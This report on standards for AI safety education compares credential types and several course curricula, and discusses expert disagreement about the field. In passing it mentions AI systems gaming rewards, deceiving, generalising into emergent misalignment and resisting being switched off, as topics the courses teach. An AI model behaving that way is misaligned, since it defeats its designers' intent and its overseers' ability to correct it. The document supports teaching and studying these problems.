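# Standards for teaching AI safety: curricula, teachers and credentials

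## AI safety, and the words used for courses and qualifications

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Universities teach it in courses and degree programmes, other organisations run short online programmes, and research groups take on fellows. No organisation decides what a course in AI safety must contain, who may teach it, or what a qualification in it certifies. Medicine and nuclear power have such bodies, and proposals for similar arrangements in AI safety range from a shared syllabus to a legal licence. These proposals differ greatly in what they would require and of whom, but the words used to describe them often obscure the differences.

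### What the field covers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a very capable machine could threaten humanity's existence. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into five technical problems. The first two are that a system may cause damage as a side effect of pursuing its goal, and that it may score well on the measured goal without doing what its designers wanted (reward hacking). The other three are how to supervise a system on tasks that people cannot easily check, how to let it try new actions without disaster, and how to keep it reliable when inputs differ from its training data. Later work added alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals people intend), control (limiting the harm a system can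 do) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Many people in the field now also work on tests for dangerous capabilities and on governance.

Researchers disagree about what AI safety covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. They argue that it should include any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which puts algorithmic bias, misinformation and privacy alongside large-scale terrorism and harm from autonomous systems. They think many safety researchers would probably agree if asked, but in practice often speak as if the field were about catastrophic risks from future systems, or were a branch of safety engineering. A separate community works on present harms, usually under the name AI ethics, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the two communities as still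 repeating the same argument. Researchers also disagree about whether safety includes security. A narrow usage limits "safety" to unintentional harm and leaves deliberate attacks to AI security, but *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points to influential documents, including the *International AI Safety Report*, that use the word for the full range of risks from advanced AI.

The dispute matters to anyone who sets a syllabus or an examination. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini note, the boundaries of a discipline shape what its researchers have to read and whom the public and politicians treat as experts. A course on the narrow view can leave out bias and surveillance, which a course on the wide view has to cover, yet graduates of both will say that they have studied AI safety.

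### How people enter it

People enter AI safety by several routes, and many use more than one. Some teach themselves from papers and online reading lists. Others join a short course, often part-time and online, in which a small group works through set readings with a facilitator, who leads discussion of material that someone else chose. Fellowships give participants some months to work on a research project, usually under an experienced mentor. University students may take a single module in AI safety, or write a thesis on it within a degree in computer science, philosophy or public policy. Employers are free to hire people who have followed none of these routes.

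### Five kinds of credential

Proposals for standards use five terms that sound alike. The terms differ in who does the assessing, what they assess, and what happens to someone who lacks the status the term describes.

| Term | Who judges | What they judge | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of completion | The course provider | Attendance, or a test on the course's own material | No legal effect |
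| Certification | A certifying body | Whether a person meets a standard of competence | The person may usually still do the work, but may not claim the credential |
| Accreditation | An outside body | Whether an organisation is fit to teach, examine, certify or audit | The organisation can usually operate, but without that outside check |
| Registration | Whoever keeps the list | Anything from a name and address to a full assessment | Depends on the law behind the list |
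| Licence | A government agency, or a body acting with its authority | Whether a person meets the legal requirements | The person may not do the work |

*Defining Features of Quality Certification and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010), a guide from the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, an American organisation that sets standards for credentialing, distinguishes two kinds of certificate that a student might receive for completing a course. A certificate of attendance shows that someone was present and perhaps took part. An "assessment-based" certificate also requires the student to pass a test at the end, which the provider matches to its own learning goals. The second kind is worth more, but it only shows that the student learned what one course taught, which may be outdated. Assessment-based certificates generally have no expiry date.

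In the certification procedure that the Institute for Credentialing Excellence describes, the certifying body first carries out a job analysis, a study of what practitioners do that draws on people who hold the job or on their employers. It then writes an examination that covers the knowledge and skills the study identified. Trained panellists set the pass mark by judging how a person with the necessary competence would perform. Candidates sit the examination under supervision, and those who pass receive a credential that lapses unless they renew it. This procedure requires a job that someone can describe, so an organisation that wanted to certify "AI safety professionals" would first have to decide whether it meant people who test models, people who do alignment research, or people who write policy.

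The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment*, an international standard for organisations that certify people, distinguishes competence from qualification. It defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", and qualification as education, training or work experience that a person can demonstrate. The draft also treats it as a threat to impartiality when one organisation both trains and certifies people. It allows this, but the organisation must keep the two activities independent, and it may not make its own course the only way to qualify for the examination where an equivalent exists elsewhere. ISO and IEC published the finished text, *Conformity assessment* (2026), in March 2026.

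Accreditation is a judgement about organisations that test or certify. A certification body examines people, products or companies. UKAS, the national accreditation body appointed by the British government, examines certification bodies, which its *Accreditation vs Certification* calls checking the checkers. Accreditation covers only specific activities. A laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens is not automatically accredited to test other samples or to test for other antigens. By the same logic, accreditation to certify cybersecurity staff would not show whether an organisation is fit to certify people in AI safety.

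Registration has the widest range of meanings of the five terms. It can mean only that a person has filed some details and been put on a list. *Regulation* (2006), the magazine of the Cato Institute, ranks it as the least restrictive of the three usual forms of state control over an occupation. In the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for American state governments, certification and licensing both bar people who lack them from using a job title, but registration does not. Elsewhere a professional body may admit people to its register only after assessing them thoroughly, so an employer can learn very little from the word alone.

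The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certifications and licenses* distinguishes the two credentials by who issues them. Non-governmental bodies issue certifications, while government agencies award licences, which give holders the legal authority to work in an occupation. Practising without a licence is illegal. According to Lehigh University, 30 percent of the American labour force needs a licence, up from about 5 percent when the economist Milton Friedman attacked licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* more than half a century ago.

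### Where official documents disagree

Actual usage is less consistent than these definitions, as two British publications on AI assurance show. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how far people can trust an AI system, and it includes audits. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reserves certification for people and accreditation for organisations in its glossary, but its findings discuss the "accreditation or certification" of individual professionals. Groves and colleagues warn that the practitioners they interviewed did not always share the glossary's definitions, which may explain the inconsistency.

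The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) departs further from the American institute's definitions. Its explanatory passage presents professional certification as a chance to develop knowledge, and professional registration as an assessment of skills a person already has. Under the institute's definitions, what the roadmap calls certification resembles a course with a certificate, and what it calls registration resembles certification. Elsewhere, the roadmap describes both as schemes for individuals who demonstrate the necessary skills.

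The National Governors Association notes that American states often call an occupation "certified" when its members cannot lawfully provide certain services without the credential, which makes it a licence. Some states call schoolteachers' credentials certifications, for example, but University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point's *Program Integrity Professional Licenses* explains that federal statisticians would count them as licences. The meaning of "certificate" also varies. In the draft from ISO/IEC, it means proof that a person has gained certification, not that they have finished a course.

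The phrase "accredited university" is also awkward, because UKAS holds that only certification bodies may call themselves accredited. That rule makes sense within UKAS's own system but would exclude universities, which have long used the word. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence, in the United States, uses the word more loosely and accredits certificate programmes as well as certification programmes, according to its *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program*. The broad sense is the useful one for teaching. In that sense, accreditation means recognition by an outside body that an organisation, or a programme it runs, is fit for a stated purpose.

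### One person with all five

Suppose a software engineer earns a certificate from an eight-week online course in AI safety by attending seven of the eight discussions and handing in a short project. An employer can infer that she has encountered the main ideas and kept up with the course for two months. To judge whether she understood those ideas, the employer would need to know how strictly the project was marked, if at all, and the certificate may not include that information.

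She then passes a proctored examination, in which a supervisor watches the candidates to prevent cheating. A certifying body with no stake in her course set the questions, so the result is evidence of her ability that doesn't depend on her teachers' opinion. It is good evidence only if the questions match the work she wants to do. After a few years she will have to renew the credential or stop using it, but her course certificate does not expire. If the course provider had also sold the examination, an employer would have reason to ask who marked it and whether paying students ever failed.

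Her degree in computer science comes from an accredited university, which means an outside body assessed the university. It did not assess her, so the accreditation would be the same whether she was the best student in her year or the weakest to graduate. Accreditation also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the university's teaching of AI safety, if it offers any.

Her name also appears on a public register, which helps a client find her and perhaps complain about her. The entry is a better reason to trust her if a professional body checked her experience and can strike her off for misconduct than if she only had to pay a fee and give an address. The client has to read the rules of admission to find out which applies.

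Finally, if the law required a licence for her work, as it does in occupations such as dentistry, she would have to stop if she lost it, however able she was. She could lose all her other credentials and still work, though she would get fewer offers. A licensing authority might accept her examination result as proof of competence. The voluntary certification would then become a legal condition of work, even if the examination stayed the same.

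### Four separate questions

People who call for "standards in AI safety education" may be asking any of four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

A curriculum sets out the content, order and learning goals of a single programme. A whole field can also publish a body of knowledge, which lists what every competent member should know. A body of knowledge is much harder to agree on because it commits people who disagree with one another to the same list, whereas a teacher with unusual views can write a curriculum alone.

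A rule about who may teach AI safety might concern a professor's research record, a facilitator's training, or teaching skill. Knowing a subject and being able to teach it are different abilities, and certification in one is weak evidence of the other.

Certificates, certification, registration and licences all affect who may claim competence, and the consequences of lacking them increase in that order. Employers and examiners often start from a competence framework, a document that lists the skills and knowledge each role requires at each level. The framework is not itself an assessment, so someone still has to devise the test, and someone has to decide whether a person who fails it should lose a job title or livelihood.

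Universities, course providers, examining bodies and audit firms all make judgments that outsiders cannot easily check. The usual remedy is accreditation, in which another body checks them against a written standard. The question of who should check these organisations therefore depends on the earlier questions, which do not depend on it in the same way. A government could open a register of AI safety practitioners without an agreed syllabus, but it could not sensibly accredit AI safety courses until someone had written down what a good one contains.

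## What AI safety courses teach

An AI safety curriculum may be a reading list, a textbook, a month of programming exercises or a university course with a final paper. Current curricula list many of the same topics, but they differ widely in what students must already know and what work they must do.

### The first curricula

Jan Leike's *AI safety syllabus* (2016), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was a reading list for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science. Hardly any of it was about safety. Leike listed textbooks on statistics, machine learning, game theory and logic, gave advice on choosing a thesis supervisor, and named four papers on safety problems only when discussing doctorates. He told students to gain expertise in machine learning first and turn to safety later, perhaps in the last year or two of a PhD, so the list assumed that readers had several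 years to prepare. 80,000 Hours added a note in April 2024 that the field had progressed substantially, and it now directs readers to newer courses.

Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals was a quicker, conceptual introduction to AI safety. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, credited it with helping hundreds of people to understand the field. But the Center said that no course had the lectures, readings and assignments that a university would expect. It added that most existing material assumed readers were already more open than average to the idea that AI could threaten human survival.

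The Center's own course assumed a background in machine learning instead. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, spent eight months on it. Most of its seven sections include written or programming assignments, and one applies accident models from older safety fields to AI. Hendrycks and his colleagues left out research that had no experimental machine-learning component. They kept the main arguments about existential risk for the last section, where an assignment encourages students to evaluate those arguments for themselves.

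Older-style reading groups still run. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, ran an *Alignment Course* under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, has its own *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week programme with no work outside the weekly meetings.

### Five curricula in use now

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course, spread over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion with a facilitator. They need to know roughly how developers train a language model, and BlueDot offers a two-hour preparatory course for those who don't. The course outline, *The technical challenge with AI*, gives about three and a half hours to methods of training safer models and a little over two and a half to interpretability. In the last unit,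 participants choose an area to work on and write a one-page document. The outline includes no examination. People who finish BlueDot's introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, receive a digital certificate of completion to show employers.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time programming course in London. Its ninth round runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spend a week building a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) and examining what happens inside it. They then spend a week on reinforcement learning, training systems by trial and error with a numerical reward, followed by a week building tests for models. They spend the final week on a research project. Applicants need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and they take a coding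 test and an interview. ARENA charges nothing and pays for travel, housing and food.

Two of the most widely used curricula are books. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) has nine chapters, which cover capabilities, risks, strategies, governance and evaluations, and then four technical problems: how to specify what a system should do, how its goals generalise beyond training, how people can supervise it, and interpretability. Grey and his co-authors, who work with the French Center for AI Safety, reported in a grant application on the funding site Manifund, also titled *AI Safety Atlas*, that more than 400 students had used the text within six months. About 250 a year came from training camps run by the organisation ML4Good, and about 100 a year from courses at two French institutions, ENS Ulm and Saclay. The book has no entry requirements or examination, so each organiser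 decides whether to add them.

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) covers deep learning and the technical problems of safety, but devotes much of its space to subjects outside computer science, including safety engineering, economics and the study of complex systems. Hendrycks argues that AI safety is a problem for society as well as for machine learning. The Center for AI Safety runs an online course based on the book and publishes the best of the participants' projects. A free version on Coursera condenses the material into three modules.

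Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, taught Harvard's graduate course *CS 2881R* in 13 weekly sessions in autumn 2025. Students needed a background in proofs, probability and information theory, an undergraduate course in machine learning, and the ability to train a basic neural network. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reported in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course, roughly half of them experienced undergraduates. The staff chose among applicants partly by a "homework zero", which asked them to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad output starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

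Students then recreated one of five safety papers with a small variation of their own, and finished with a poster and a paper of five to ten pages. Barak encouraged them to use generative AI throughout, and set more ambitious projects because they could use it. According to Rinberg, reproducing a paper's headline figure is a good assignment because it is hard to do but easy to check. He added that AI tools might soon make reproducing the figure too easy.

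### A seven-week course in Japan

Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen compared existing curricula before designing their own in *Beyond Prompting* (2026), a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They read public syllabuses and course pages for nine curricula, six from outside Japan and three from Japan, chosen as illustrations rather than as a representative sample. The university courses outside Japan usually combined machine learning basics, safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and practice in testing models. The Japanese curricula concentrated on ethics and general literacy, with little technical practice.

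Tan and colleagues' evidence for this contrast is weaker than their summary of it. They write that all six foreign entries include at least some structured technical practice, but in their table they rate two of the six, Princeton's seminar and MIT's ethics course for engineers, as "limited", as they do most of the Japanese entries. Three of the foreign courses (Stanford's, Berkeley's and Carnegie Mellon's) get a full "yes", and BlueDot gets a "partial". The Princeton rating is odd, since they describe coding projects there that replicate or extend technical safety papers.

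The new course ran at a private science and engineering university in 2024, in seven Wednesday sessions of three and a half hours. It enrolled 35 students in seven groups. Most places were for master's and doctoral students, but exchange students, including undergraduates, could also join. Tan and colleagues assigned no programming because the students' backgrounds varied so much. The first two weeks covered machine learning and basic generative models. The next four were mostly about alignment and included three guest talks. Most sessions combined a lecture or guest talk with an hour of group discussion and short presentations, followed by questions from other students.

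For the final project, each group chose a different topic and wrote a plan for dealing with its risks. The plan had to identify who might be harmed, propose tests, define success and justify its remedies. The project and its presentation counted for 50 percent of the grade, a mid-course presentation for 30 percent and attendance for 20 percent. Students needed more than 60 percent overall to pass. The assessment rewarded analysis and communication, and a student could earn credit without running a test on a model.

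At the end of the course, 19 of the 35 students answered a voluntary questionnaire. For each of three learning goals (machine-learning fundamentals, the range of applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety), 16 said they had achieved it at least somewhat and two said "not at all". Tan and colleagues see this as a sign that students can learn to reason about safety without coding. The survey can't establish that, as they partly concede, because nobody tested the students before and after, nobody marked the reports blind, and satisfied students may have been more likely to reply. Several students asked for more technical content, including coding, and Tan and colleagues plan to add short demonstrations by the instructor. The study's most concrete achievement came from one of the seven groups, whose project later became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning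 conference.

### Which topics the courses share

The table compares how the five curricula described above and the Japanese course cover twelve topics. "Yes" means the topic appears in the course's published outline or in a participant's notes on it. "Part" means the course covers only a piece of the topic or treats it as background. A dash means the topic does not appear in the outline, although it may come up in the readings.

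| Topic | BlueDot | ARENA | Atlas | Hendrycks's textbook | Harvard | Japan | Number of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended goals, such as reward hacking or deception | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 |
| Interpretability | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 |
| Training on human feedback or written principles | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | 5 |
| Tests of models' abilities and behaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | 5 |
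| Deep learning basics | part | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Governance and regulation | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Attacks on models, such as jailbreaks | part | – | – | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| AI control | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | 3 |
| Supervising tasks that people cannot easily check | yes | – | yes | – | – | part | 2 |
| Safety engineering and complex systems | – | – | – | yes | part | – | 1 |
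| Mathematical theory of agents | – | – | – | – | – | yes | 1 |
| Bias, fairness or privacy | – | – | – | part | – | part | 0 |

Four topics appear in at least five of the six courses. The evidence for BlueDot's treatment of deception is one participant's notes on the 2025 course, *Technical AI Safety*. Harvard is marked "part" for testing because students ran tests in their experiments, but Barak gave the subject no session of its own. He also named measurement as one of the course's two main themes in his introduction, *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025).

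Courses can require very different amounts of work on the same topic. Of four that cover interpretability, only ARENA necessarily has participants do interpretability work themselves. They spend most of a week writing code to find out how a transformer performs a task. BlueDot's participants spend a couple of hours on interpretability, mostly reading and discussing. In the Japanese course, it shared the sixth week with evaluation, governance and a guest talk. Hendrycks covers it in a single subsection with evaluations and monitoring, according to the Atlas team, who were arguing in a Manifund application that the Atlas has more technical depth.

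Differences between the courses often follow from their purposes. BlueDot and ARENA prepare people for technical jobs and leave governance out of these programmes. Both include AI control, as does the Atlas. The two university courses and Hendrycks's textbook do not list it, though Barak's students may well have heard about it from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who spoke on scheming and deception. The Atlas covers every topic marked "yes" for BlueDot and adds governance.

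Hendrycks is the only author of the six who gives safety engineering and complex systems a major place. In *Call for suggestions*, a forum post written while planning the course, Barak said he also hoped to draw lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control, but the published schedule lists only software and computer-vision security. Only Harvard's course gives a whole session to AI's economic effects and another to military uses and surveillance.

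The mathematical theory of agents concerns what it means for a system to pursue goals, and whether such a system would let people correct it or switch it off. The Japanese course devoted one guest talk to it. It takes up a larger share of the Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Canada that covers utility theory, power-seeking and causal models of incentives.

None of the six outlines has a full "yes" for bias, fairness and privacy. Boston University's *CS 391B* (2025), a course called Responsible AI, lists privacy and fairness first among its possible topics and teaches mathematical methods for handling them. It also covers the evaluation and interpretation of complex models, so it overlaps with the safety courses more in its methods than in the harms it addresses. The courses thus reflect the division between safety and ethics that Harding and Kirk-Giannini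 described among researchers. Six outlines are not enough to establish whether the four widely shared topics are an agreed core of what every competent person should know.

### Who chose the content

In every case a small team or a single person chose the material. BlueDot's course page names neither the people who chose its material nor any outside reviewer. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote a new chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises, after the seventh round. ARENA also takes curriculum advice from specialists, some of whom work as its teaching assistants. Its staff say that techniques in the field can become obsolete within months, and they hoped to hire someone in 2026 solely to update the material. Material that had to pass a year-long formal review could be out of date before it was approved.

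Grey and his co-authors invited the most outside comment. They had two advisers, a professor at the Sorbonne and a researcher at Anthropic, and they collected readers' ratings for each chapter. They posted the strategies chapter, *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, on a forum and asked readers to point out any major blind spot. They released the evaluations chapter as a preprint, *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025). Critics could object, but nothing required any qualified person to read the chapters or the authors to answer.

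Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher, published Hendrycks's book. The open-access edition includes praise from several professors. One of them, Barak, recommended the book even to people who disagree with some of Hendrycks's arguments. A teacher can't learn from this praise which chapters a critic would have cut. Outside reviewers saw the Japanese course only after it had run, when Tan and colleagues submitted their paper to AAAI.

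Barak asked publicly for suggestions before he taught the Harvard course. He disclosed on the syllabus that he also works at OpenAI, and invited students to raise any concern with him or the university. The syllabus names ten guest lecturers: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind and two from non-profit research organisations. A reader commenting on Barak's mid-course notes, *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), quoted his remark that OpenAI speakers were easier for him to get and expressed surprise, since other programmes had drawn speakers from across the field.

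In Harvard's official course evaluation (2025), one student wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and should have encouraged students to question the guests. The same student thought that putting nearly every session on YouTube made controversial discussion unlikely. Another valued the course because it taught how the technology industry and nearby laboratories think about safety. These are individual comments, but the first describes a real weakness in a syllabus that nobody independent has checked, because students hear about the work they ought to examine from the people who did it.

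The courses also draw on one another. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind lectured at Harvard, spoke at ARENA and gave BlueDot a testimonial, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research spoke at both Harvard and ARENA. BlueDot's interpretability readings have included work by Charbel-Raphael Segerie, one of the Atlas's authors. The Fields Academy recommends both Hendrycks's textbook and Barak's lecture notes. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, paid for work on the Atlas and supports ARENA. Some of the agreement in the table may therefore come from shared people, readings and money, and it is weaker evidence than six independent choices would be.

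### What students learned and where they went

Most of the evidence that these courses work is student opinion. At Harvard, 35 of 65 students gave the course an overall rating, and 23 of them called it excellent. The average was 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department. They rated the feedback on their work lower, at 3.59, slightly below the department's average. The ratings don't measure how much students learned, and nearly half the class gave no overall rating.

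The students' papers are better evidence, because outsiders can judge them. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) page displays the course's approximately 23 final projects. One group studied how a model can pick up another model's hidden traits from data that seem unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. But readers can't tell from the papers how much the course contributed. Its staff had admitted students partly on their ability to reproduce a safety result, which was a smaller version of the final assignment. Some students also arrived with a strong interest in the field. In the class's first weekly blog post, *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, Jay, Natalia and Atticus explained why they had enrolled. Jay already helped to run Harvard's AI safety student group.

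ARENA asked the 29 participants in its seventh round, held in January and February 2026, to rate their own skills before and after the course. Their average confidence rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10 in interpretability, from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 in testing models. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken more than nine weeks, about twice as long as the course. All 29 answered, so the results don't suffer from the missing replies that affect the Harvard and Japanese surveys. But these large gains are self-reported, and people who had just enjoyed a month of intensive work with free housing had reason to rate themselves generously. ARENA's staff acknowledge that self-assessment is imperfect. They tested programming ability before admission but report no test at the end.

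The career results from that round are modest so far. On the last day, four participants were in a hiring process for a technical safety job, one of them as a direct result of attending. Nearly all the others were applying or planning to apply. ARENA tells applicants that alumni of earlier rounds have gone on to work at Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, but it doesn't say what proportion of alumni found such jobs. Any such figure would be hard to interpret, because many participants might have found jobs in the field without the course. ARENA offered places to 34 of about 370 applicants, chosen partly for their likelihood of pursuing AI safety, and three of those who attended were already AI safety researchers.

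BlueDot's figures cover far more people but show less about each of them. BlueDot Impact claims on its course page to have trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, with hundreds now "working on making AI go well". If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, that is less than one in ten. Longterm Wiki, a third-party site that summarises BlueDot's web pages, gives a much higher figure, with 25 percent of graduates reporting "impactful roles" within six months. The two claims may use different definitions or count different people, and the summary does not include the number of graduates who answered. BlueDot looks for promising participants during its courses, introduces them to hiring managers and makes grants to some of them, so when one of them finds work, the introduction may have helped more than the course content.

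The available measures of the Atlas are adoption and readers' ratings. By the team's own figures, newer chapters average 4.2 out of 5 and older ones 3.7. Several course organisers have used the book more than once, which is a reasonable sign that teachers find it useful.

Some providers already collect information that would allow a stronger study. ARENA scores applicants on a coding test, so it could compare the skills and jobs of those just above and just below the admission cutoff a year or two later. The two groups would have started with similar programming ability, although interviews also affect who gets in. Each round has only about 30 places, so ARENA would need to combine several rounds to draw conclusions from any difference. Harvard and the Japanese university could more simply give students the same short test in the first and last weeks. This would measure knowledge instead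 of confidence, though it wouldn't show what the students would have learned elsewhere.

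## Whether AI safety has an agreed body of knowledge

One argument against creating a qualification in AI safety is that examiners need an agreed body of knowledge to decide what every holder should have learned, and AI safety has none. If both claims are true, AI safety cannot yet have a qualification, and anyone who offers one certifies only that candidates have studied what the examiner thinks important. The overlap between the six courses compared above does not prove that an agreed body of knowledge exists, since several of their designers drew on the same readings, speakers and funders.

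### What people would have to agree on

Credentials can be issued without agreement across a whole field. A certificate of completion requires agreement only within the organisation that issues it. Certification requires more, but a certifying body bases its examination on a job analysis, so it needs agreement about one job rather than a whole field. Clinical ethics consultants, for example, can be certified even though people in their field still disagree about moral questions.

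*Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), the guidelines for undergraduate degrees usually known as CS2023, sets out a body of knowledge made up of topics and learning outcomes. It recommends one of four skill levels for each core topic: explain, apply, evaluate or develop. People who disagree about whether an argument is sound can still agree that a graduate should be able to explain it. For example, a student can explain why an advanced AI system might resist being switched off without believing that it would, and an examiner who thinks the argument is wrong can still mark the answer.

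The higher skill levels require more agreement. To mark a candidate's test of a model, examiners need a shared view of what a good test looks like. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that a qualification needs agreement on which topics to cover and on what counts as good work at the skill level it claims to certify.

### What AI experts know and believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. They rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale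 from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated nine statements about AI and its risks, before and after reading a short passage.

The table gives the percentage of respondents who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it. The last two ideas come from machine learning.

| Idea | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33 | 30 |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems as they become more capable than people | 58 | 63 |
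| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63 | 70 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77 | 80 |
| Empirical risk minimisation: training a model to make as few errors as possible on its examples | 43 | 26 |
| Markov random fields: a way to represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41 | 44 |

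Field does not separate the two lowest answers, so the share who had never heard of an idea is unknown. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About another 16 percent must have known a little about it.

These figures are weak evidence for the second premise. Researchers specialise, and more than 40 percent of the same experts knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, even though machine learning has textbooks, degrees and a body of knowledge that few people would dispute. Field's numbers show that ideas from AI safety have not spread far into the rest of AI research, but they don't measure whether safety researchers agree on those ideas.

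In Field's survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43 percent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 35 percent thought that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they behave badly. Average agreement with that last statement was 1.29 out of 5 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics. Field describes two clusters of belief, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and another as an uncontrollable agent.

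Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample probably account for part of the difference. Respondents also read passages about AI, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which did not clearly change their opinions. The passages might have changed more minds if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, but respondents read for less than five minutes, so this is a weak test.

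The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. About one in ten people replied, and only 87 reached the final third of the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. The nine averages Field gives for them are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The second premise depends on whether safety researchers agree among themselves, and ratings from seven people, mostly from one programme, can't show that.

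### Severe future risks and present harms

The best-known division in the field is between people who prioritize severe future risks and people who prioritize harms AI already causes. The Center for AI Safety took the first position in a 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent on the same side answered that people "rule out [catastrophic risk] as impossible".

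Other respondents thought the warnings focused on the wrong danger. One wrote that the most pressing risk today is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not "evil AI destroying humanity". Another pointed to "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as false news that destroys a common view of the world, automation that increases inequality, and autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation. On this view, a course that concentrates on rogue machines will teach students to look for harm from the wrong source.

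Courses on the social effects of AI reflect the second position. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) examined six of them, including one on fairness in machine learning and one on law and ethics. The six were selected because they covered harms such as bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and surveillance. None of the harms named in the paper involves people losing control of an AI system. None of the six AI safety courses compared earlier gives bias, fairness and privacy full treatment.

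The two sides have some common ground. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, see a growing consensus on the core of AI ethics teaching, which includes "technical robustness and safety" alongside fairness, accountability, privacy, human oversight, social and environmental well-being, and human rights. Their proposed course sorts failures of AI systems into five types: flawed data, badly specified goals, poor generalisation, misuse by people, and weak oversight. A recruitment tool that learns to discriminate from old hiring records belongs to the first type, and a system that games its reward belongs to the second. People on both sides could teach from such a list, though they would disagree about how many hours each type deserves.

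### What the consensus documents settle

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports on an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Participants sorted technical research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. They left out policy research. They did not agree on vocabulary, because researchers use "a variety of non-equivalent definitions", and Song and colleagues do not claim that the definitions in their glossary are better than others.

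After a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and misuse. This had been a subsection of control in 2025, and the organisers gave it more prominence because the number of incidents was growing. The new edition lists sexual abuse imagery and harm to users' mental health alongside biological weapons and loss of control, so researchers who disagree about which harms matter most can apparently sign the same agenda.

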